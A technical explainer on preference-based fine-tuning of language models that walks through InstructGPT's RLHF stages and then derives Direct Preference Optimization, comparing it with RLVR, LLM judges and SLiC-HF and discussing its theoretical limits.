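# RLHF without a separately trained reward model: which training stages disappear, what is saved and what remains

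## The three stages of RLHF and the ways to do without a trained reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers can correct this by showing the model good answers to imitate, but good answers are laborious to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those comparisons into a training signal.

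Researchers first used RLHF in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 they applied it to language models, on tasks such as summarising text. Its standard form dates from InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in detail. ChatGPT was trained the same way, with small differences in data collection. Developers have since added many more stages and far more data, so InstructGPT's recipe is out of date, but every claim that a newer method removes a stage still refers to one of its three.

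### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage trains a pretrained model on a set of example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers. Of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, the contractors wrote 11,295, and customers trying out earlier versions of the model wrote the other 1,430. Training uses the same loss as pretraining and raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

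This stage produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which answers questions instead of extending them. It generates most of the answers that people will later compare. It is also the starting point for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model becomes the reference model, and the policy must not drift too far from it during later training.

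### Reward modelling

The second stage uses prompts with several answers each to train a network that gives any answer a single score. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,207 training prompts at this stage, and for each one a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking collects data efficiently because a ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

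To get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has some underlying strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths imperfectly. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

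where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and OpenAI's team simply shifted it until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. (This indifference to constants looks like a technicality, but the derivation of Direct Preference Optimization depends on it.)

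Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $D$ for the set of preference pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person made, averaged over the pairs. A pair that the network orders correctly by one point contributes 0.31 to the loss, and a pair that it gets wrong by one point contributes 1.31.

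The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass because the same answer appeared in different pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the model then had to process each answer only once.

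In a test that split the contractors into five groups, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model therefore predicts contractors' preferences almost as well as they agree with one another, but that agreement is modest, and the next stage optimises strongly for a noisy estimate of what people want.

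The policies came in three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, but all were trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and using it would have greatly increased the computation in the third stage. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies.

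### Reinforcement learning

The third stage takes the SFT model, the reward model and a fresh supply of prompts. OpenAI used 31,144, all from customers. Nobody wrote or ranked answers for them, because the policy writes its own. Training goes round a loop:

1. The policy generates an answer to a prompt. Such an answer is a rollout.
2. The reward model scores it.
3. A penalty lowers the score if the policy now finds the answer much more probable than the reference model does.
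4. An update makes well-scored answers more probable and badly scored ones less so, and the loop starts again with the changed policy.

InstructGPT went through about 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, which comes to some 500 rounds and roughly eight answers per prompt. The quantity that the loop tries to maximise is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

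with $D$ now standing for the set of prompts, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average over the policy's answers of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. InstructGPT used 0.02.

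The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of answer it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's team found that scores on some public benchmarks fell during this stage despite the penalty. They countered the drop by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

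RLHF uses reinforcement learning because the policy draws the discrete tokens of an answer at random, and one cannot differentiate through the draw to see how a small change in the weights would have changed the score. The algorithm has to try out answers and learn from their scores. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which raises a token's probability if the outcome was better than expected at that point in the answer and lowers it if the outcome was worse. Another network, the value model, supplies this expectation. It learns during training to predict the reward still to come from a partly written answer. PPO also limits the size of each step. With OpenAI's setting, once an update has pushed a token's probability about 20% in the desired direction, the token stops contributing until the next batch.

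The third stage therefore uses four networks. It trains the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. InstructGPT's value model started as a copy of the reward model and also had 6 billion parameters.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

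A later algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, does without the value model. It has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If answer $i$ in a group gets reward $r_i$, its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

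where $G$ is the number of answers. Suppose two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. The good ones get an advantage of $+1$, the bad ones $-1$, and every token in an answer shares its answer's figure. If all four earn the same, the group offers nothing to learn from. It is easy to confuse this saving with the one at issue here. GRPO drops the *value* model. It still needs a reward for every answer, and a trained reward model can perfectly well supply it.

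### Three changes under one description

"RLHF without a reward model" can describe three quite different alterations to this pipeline.

The most radical approach is a direct preference loss, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known example. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that the policy can serve as the reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for that answer. This replaces the score in the reward-model loss, giving a single supervised-style loss on preference pairs. Each update raises the implicit reward of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and no answers have to be generated during training. DPO therefore removes the separate reward model's training, the reinforcement learning loop and the value model.

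DPO still needs preference pairs, which can come from collecting and comparing answers or from a public dataset. It also needs a reference model, normally the SFT model. When that is not available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. A reward model also remains in one sense, as the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", indicates.

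Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the task is to sum all primes below 20, a few lines of code can compare the final answer with 77 and return 1 or 0. For a programming task, the check can be a set of unit tests. This removes the need to collect preference pairs and fit a reward model, and Lambert reports that most RLVR set-ups do without one. The policy must still generate answers, usually several per prompt, and learn from them through PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm.

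The human work shifts to assembling a large set of problems with reliable checks. The problems must also be of suitable difficulty, because a problem the model always or never solves gives no training signal. Many teams therefore filter beforehand for problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The larger limitation is that the method covers only tasks with such checks. A unit test can't measure whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful, and requests like that were the reason for learning a reward from people in the first place.

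The third change keeps a scorer but does not train one. Developers give a general-purpose language model a prompt, two answers and written instructions for judging, and it selects one answer or a tie. They do this because human preference data is expensive. If the judge scores rollouts during reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning loop remains, and the judge may write out an explanation before each verdict, whereas a trained reward model produces a single number in one pass. Judges also have known biases, including toward longer answers and answers resembling their own. Lambert finds that they tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward model benchmarks.

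| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward modelling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference loss (DPO) | Keeps it | Removes the separate network, keeps the preference pairs | Removes it |
| Rule or test as reward (RLVR) | Usually keeps it | Removes it; a check supplies the reward | Keeps it |
| Language model as judge | Keeps it | Alters it; a prompted model replaces the trained one | Keeps it, with the judge as scorer |

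These changes can also be combined. A judge can label the preference pairs for DPO, in which case it runs before training and there is no RL loop. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, applies DPO to preference pairs and then adds a stage of RLVR.

### The missing network or the missing loop

Classic RLHF trains a reward model and has the policy generate answers during training. DPO does neither. It has a reputation for being simpler and using fewer resources, which is usually explained by the lack of a reward model, but comparing only these two methods cannot show which of the two omissions is responsible.

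InstructGPT's setup suggests that the reinforcement learning loop uses more compute than training the reward model. The reward model was about one twenty-ninth the size of the largest policy and was trained in a single pass over its data. In the third stage, the full-size policy generated hundreds of thousands of answers token by token, and three other networks processed each answer.

RLVR is a better test because it drops the reward model and keeps the loop. If the reward model used most of the computing resources, RLVR should need only slightly more than DPO, but it needs considerably more. Lambert describes generating rollouts as a strong bottleneck in training reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so most of the hardware may stand idle until the longest answer in a batch is done. Teams respond by running generation and training on separate groups of processors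 and passing weights and answers between them, which takes considerable engineering. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning answers are far longer than the chat answers of 2022 (InstructGPT capped its own at about a thousand tokens), so some of the computation comes from the length of the answers and would shrink if they were shorter.

Two other methods show that using a trained reward model and generating answers during training are independent choices. Rejection sampling keeps the reward model but doesn't use reinforcement learning. The policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model selects the best, and the policy is then trained on those with supervised fine-tuning. Online DPO keeps the direct loss but generates new answers from the current policy during training, so it needs some way to judge them. Both the reward model and the generation step add memory use, computing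 time and engineering work. Measurements are needed to determine how much of DPO's saving comes from omitting the reward model and how much from omitting the sampling loop.

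## The mathematical result that merges reward modelling and reinforcement learning

A single piece of algebra lets DPO omit both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that best balances reward against drift from the reference model. That policy has an exact formula in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the loss that normally trains a reward model, which produced a loss that trains the policy.

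### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r(x,y)$. With the prompt fixed, the formulas can leave it out and write $\pi(y)$ for $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so both parts of the RLHF objective fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

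Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then brings everything into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between two distributions. The trouble is the denominator, whose values over all possible answers do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution (the sum keeps its $x$ because it differs from prompt to prompt):

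$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$, not on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

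The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley had already given the formula for language models before 2023, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. The derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same optimum for human preferences and for verifiable rewards.

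People still run the reinforcement learning loop because the formula is hard to use. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. PPO and GRPO instead approach $\pi^*$ by trial and error.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy would be the best one:

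$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable sum is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

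The normalising term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels, because the preference model uses only the difference between their rewards. If people had instead scored each answer out of ten, a loss fitted to those scores would still contain the term.

The last step replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Its implicit reward is $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and, as in reward modelling, training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable:

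$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big)\big].$$

The resulting loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. It averages over recorded preference pairs, whereas the reinforcement learning objective averages over answers the policy generates. Training therefore requires no sampling from the policy, and the whole loss can be differentiated directly. The same substitution works when people rank several answers, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings.

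The cancelled term also explains why DPO needs no value model. Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but that without a correction of this kind PPO's updates can vary widely from batch to batch. PPO can train a value model to estimate the term. Some earlier RLHF work instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the term from one sample. DPO doesn't have to estimate the term because it does not appear in DPO's loss.

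### Two answers and an 80% preference

A simple example shows that the two methods give the same result. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and people choose A 80% of the time.

The classic method fits a reward first. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between the scores must satisfy $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.8$, so it is $\log 4 \approx 1.386$. If B scores 0, A scores 1.386. The best policy at $\beta = 1$ then weights A by $0.5\times 4 = 2$ and B by $0.5\times 1 = 0.5$. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor of 4 becomes $4^2 = 16$, so the weights are 8 and 0.5 and the probabilities are about 0.94 and 0.06.

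DPO has no explicit reward score, only implicit rewards for A and B, whose difference is the margin, $m$. With 80% of the labels favouring A, the average loss is $-0.8\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-m)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, so again $m = \log 4 \approx 1.386$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, in general, the ideal margin is the log-odds of the preference. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, leaving $\beta\log(\pi(A)/\pi(B)) = \log 4$. The policy's odds are therefore 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 16 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$, which give the same probabilities as before.

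At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, an 80% preference would give odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. That is a difference of 13.9 in log-probability, or only 0.14 per token over a hundred-token answer.

When the reference model is not neutral, its own odds multiply the result. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general formula for a perfectly trained policy, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer:

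$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model had given A only 10%, the odds at $\beta = 1$ would be $\tfrac{1}{9}\times 4$, and the trained policy would still produce the less popular answer 69% of the time. The formula applies to both RLHF and DPO, though Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods differ in cases like this one.

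### One pair, its loss and its gradient

In practice the calculation starts from log-probabilities. A language model assigns an answer the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and figures around $-50$ are ordinary. With $\beta = 0.1$, one pair might look like this:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −48 |
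| Log-probability under the policy | −48 | −52 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (log-ratio times 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The margin is $0.2 - (-0.4) = 0.6$, so the policy predicts that a person would pick the chosen answer with probability $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$, and the loss is $-\log 0.65 \approx 0.44$. Before training, the policy was a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

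The loss depends only on the margin, so a policy with log-probabilities of $-55$ for the chosen answer and $-59$ for the rejected one would have the same loss of 0.44, even though both answers would have become less likely than they were under the reference model. A positive margin also does not mean that the policy favours the chosen answer. With log-probabilities of $-49.5$ and $-48.5$, the margin is $+0.1$, but the rejected answer is still more probable. Wills and colleagues explain that the margin compares ratios to the reference model, not the raw probabilities from which the policy draws its answers.

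The gradient gives the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r)-\hat r(y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight of the pair in the table has fallen to 0.35, and a pair with the opposite margin, $-0.6$, would have a weight of 0.65. Once the implicit reward favours the chosen answer by a wide margin, the weight approaches zero and the pair contributes almost nothing.

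Rafailov and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model began a summary and then repeated the word "when" until it reached the length limit. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep improving indefinitely by making rejected answers less likely, which damages the model's ability to produce coherent text.

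### Every reward function has a counterpart

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio of two policies does not limit which preferences it can express, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability and $\beta$ is positive.

"Direct Preference Optimization" defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. They also lead to the same best policy, because the extra amount multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ divides out. Any function in an equivalence class therefore works equally well for RLHF.

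By the theorem, every class contains a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof constructs this member by subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. By the rearranged formula above, the result is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the best policy for $r$. In the two-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the scores were 1.386 and 0, and $\log Z$ was $\log 2.5 = 0.916$. Subtracting gives 0.470 and $-0.916$, which are $\log(0.8/0.5)$ and $\log(0.2/0.5)$.

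Each class has only one such member. If there were two, they would differ by some amount $f(x)$, and one policy would be the other multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the factor is 1 and the two members are identical.

So DPO can express any preferences that a separate reward model could, but it also has the same limits. Under Bradley-Terry, if 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then 94% must prefer A to C. If people's choices break that rule, no single score per answer can fit them, even with a larger network. The theorem also covers all possible policies, so it does not guarantee that a particular network can represent the right one or that training will find it.

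### What "no reward model" means

DPO keeps the reward model but changes its form. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert explains that DPO fits a reward model whose best policy is the network itself, and that people commonly misunderstand it as training a policy instead of a reward model. In *Lecture 6*, he calls the best policy and the reward "two views of the same object".

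A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Subtracting an answer's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained policy, then multiplying by $\beta$, gives a score that can be compared with those of other answers to the same prompt. The code printed in the paper by Rafailov's team returns these scores along with the loss. DPO therefore removes the need for a second network with its own training run. The statistical task of inferring a reward from people's choices remains, as does every problem with the choices themselves.

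### What the loss still requires

The DPO formula uses preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes both answers and people label them. In public datasets, the answers usually come from another model. Unlike DPO, PPO can also learn from prompts for which nobody has compared answers.

The loss derived here requires a reference model, whose log-probabilities appear in every term. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute these log-probabilities for the whole dataset once, before training, and then unload the model. Later losses omit the reference model, but they are different from the loss derived here.

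The derivation would allow any starting policy. In practice, training begins with the SFT model, which is also the reference model, so every margin is initially zero.

In the closed-form optimum, a smaller $\beta$ means a policy further from the reference model, but training runs do not always follow this. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so halving it halves the first updates. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at four values of $\beta$, with five runs each. The policy ended furthest from the reference model at $\beta = 0.002$, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. That difference fits the theory, but at the smallest value, 0.0005, the policy hardly moved.

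Lambert's description of DPO as stepping exactly to the solution that $\beta$ prescribes is true of the optimum, but Kruzhilov's runs show how far from the optimum training can stop. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update, partly hide the effect. The loss contains $\beta$ and the log-ratios only as a product, so two runs with different $\beta$ can show nearly the same loss curve while their policies have moved very different distances. One therefore cannot choose $\beta$ by comparing losses.

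### SLiC-HF, an earlier direct loss

Google's *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on preference pairs in May 2023, earlier in the same month as DPO. Its loss penalises the model unless the log-probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed amount. A second term trains the model to keep imitating good answers, which keeps it close to its supervised training without a reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents DPO and SLiC-HF as two functions of the same margin, but the margins differ, because SLiC-HF compares raw probabilities and DPO compares the ratios of those probabilities to the reference model's.

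One variant of SLiC-HF trains directly on human preference pairs. In the other, the SFT model generates eight answers per prompt, and a separately trained ranking or reward model sorts them into pairs. Zhao and colleagues tested both on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model. Their ranking model rated the SFT model's summaries above human-written ones 45% of the time, compared with 83% for the first variant and 86% for the second.

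Those results are biased in favour of the second variant, since the same ranking model had picked its training pairs. They also favour the direct variant, because the team used the ranking model to decide which checkpoint to keep after its summaries kept getting longer and training never settled. The direct variant therefore still needed a trained ranking model to decide when to stop, though not for the training itself.

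Lambert credits SLiC-HF as the first modern algorithm of this kind and notes that it did not catch on. Other methods from the same period removed only part of the standard pipeline. RRHF, for example, replaced reinforcement learning with a ranking loss, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it still used a reward model to rank the answers.

### The original DPO experiments

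Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their default settings were a $\beta$ of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They report almost no tuning, though they raised $\beta$ to 0.5 for summarisation.

The sentiment task was the most controlled. GPT-2-large had to turn the opening words of a film review into a positive review, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores turned these into six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 pairs in total. Because the true reward was known, the team could plot the reward each method achieved against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence.

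DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the true reward directly from the classifier, with no learned reward model to introduce errors. Both methods optimize the same objective, so PPO's search must have stopped short of the optimum. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap was inherent in PPO and how much came from this implementation.

The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model and existing human preferences over another model's summaries. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen). PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

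In a direct comparison, people also preferred DPO, by 58% to 42% over 272 responses. If the responses were independent, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the lead is real but could be small. GPT-4's judgement of the same match depended on the prompt. DPO won 54% of the time when GPT-4 was asked for a precise and concise summary, and 47% when it was asked only which summary better covered the main points. The main results use the first prompt because it agreed better with the human win rates. That choice is reasonable, but a result four points above 50% is hard to rely on when rewording the prompt changes it by seven points.

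The dialogue task used the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected reply. A copy of Pythia fine-tuned on the chosen replies stood in for the missing SFT model. GPT-4 judged DPO's best replies better than the chosen replies in the test set and about as good as those from "best of 128", which generates 128 replies to each prompt and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest.

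The team had no working PPO model to compare with here. They tried a publicly available one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used best of 128 as a rough stand-in. The evidence that DPO matches PPO therefore came from film reviews and Reddit summaries, and later studies that compared the two more closely had good reason to start with the quality of the PPO runs. Other groups also found the claim of almost no tuning harder to reproduce than the loss itself. Lambert recalls that they needed until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings with which DPO worked.

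## Theoretical limits of the merger and tests of them

DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy only if several assumptions hold. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the networks must be able to represent both the true reward and its optimal policy. The preference pairs must cover the answers the policy might give and be numerous enough to determine what people prefer. Real training runs violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations hurt both methods equally, while others favour one of them.

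### Preferences that no score can explain

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the optimal policy is the reference model. DPO has the same optimal policy because it fits the same preference model.

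Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that pooling raters with different views often produces such cycles. They suggest research into models that predict the winner of a comparison directly, without scoring each answer. Such a model could replace the reward model in two-stage RLHF, but DPO would need a different loss because its loss is built from scores.

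### Answers that appear in no pair

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each with a probability of one third under the reference model. Every preference pair compares A with B, and people choose A 80% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A is four times as probable as B. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0 for A, B and C satisfy this, but so do 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, or 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95. A policy can therefore answer C 95% of the time and still minimize the loss.

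A separate reward model fitted to the same pairs would score A 1.386 points above B. It would also score C, because the network outputs a number for any answer. If B's score is 0 and C's is $c$, the optimal policy's probabilities for A, B and C are in the ratio $4 : 1 : e^c$. C's probability is then 1% if $c = -3$, 17% if $c = 0$, and 80% if $c = 3$. The pairs contain no evidence about which score is right, and each possible score corresponds to one of the policies that tie under the DPO loss. The reward model's score for C is therefore a guess, which may be good or bad.

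In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to any answer the policy writes, including C. If all scores lie within a range of width $R$, the optimal policy can make no answer more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. The DPO loss sets no such limit on C, and C's probability depends on the path training takes. If each answer had its own adjustable weight, gradient descent would raise A's and lower B's by equal amounts and leave C's unchanged, giving probabilities of 0.57 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.29 for C. In a language model, all answers share the same weights, so updates on A and B also affect C.

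In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that offline methods such as DPO converge to the optimal policy if and only if a global coverage condition holds. Roughly, the reference model must give reasonable probability to every answer that any policy in the class might favour. A weaker, partial coverage condition is enough for online reinforcement learning. Their fix, HyPO, keeps a DPO-style loss on the recorded pairs and applies the KL penalty to unlabelled answers from the current policy. This restrains C without a reward model or new labels, but the model has to generate text during training again. Swamy and colleagues note that adding such a penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap to online methods.

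### A policy network that cannot represent the optimum

DPO can express any reward only if the network can represent every policy, but a real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers and can represent only some policies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyze this case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Given unlimited data, DPO selects the implicit reward the network can express whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. DPO finds the RLHF policy if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which comparisons are common.

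Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers weights of $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot raise the first answer's probability without lowering the second's. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

Now suppose that almost all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. The first is one point better, so the ideal margin is 1, and at $\beta = 1$ DPO reaches it by setting $\theta = 1$. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best answer is now the rarest, and the average reward has fallen to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set $\theta$ to about $-1$ and get an average reward of 2.42. If most pairs had compared the first answer with the second, DPO would have set $\theta = -0.5$ and averaged 2.20,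 even though people's preferences are the same in both datasets.

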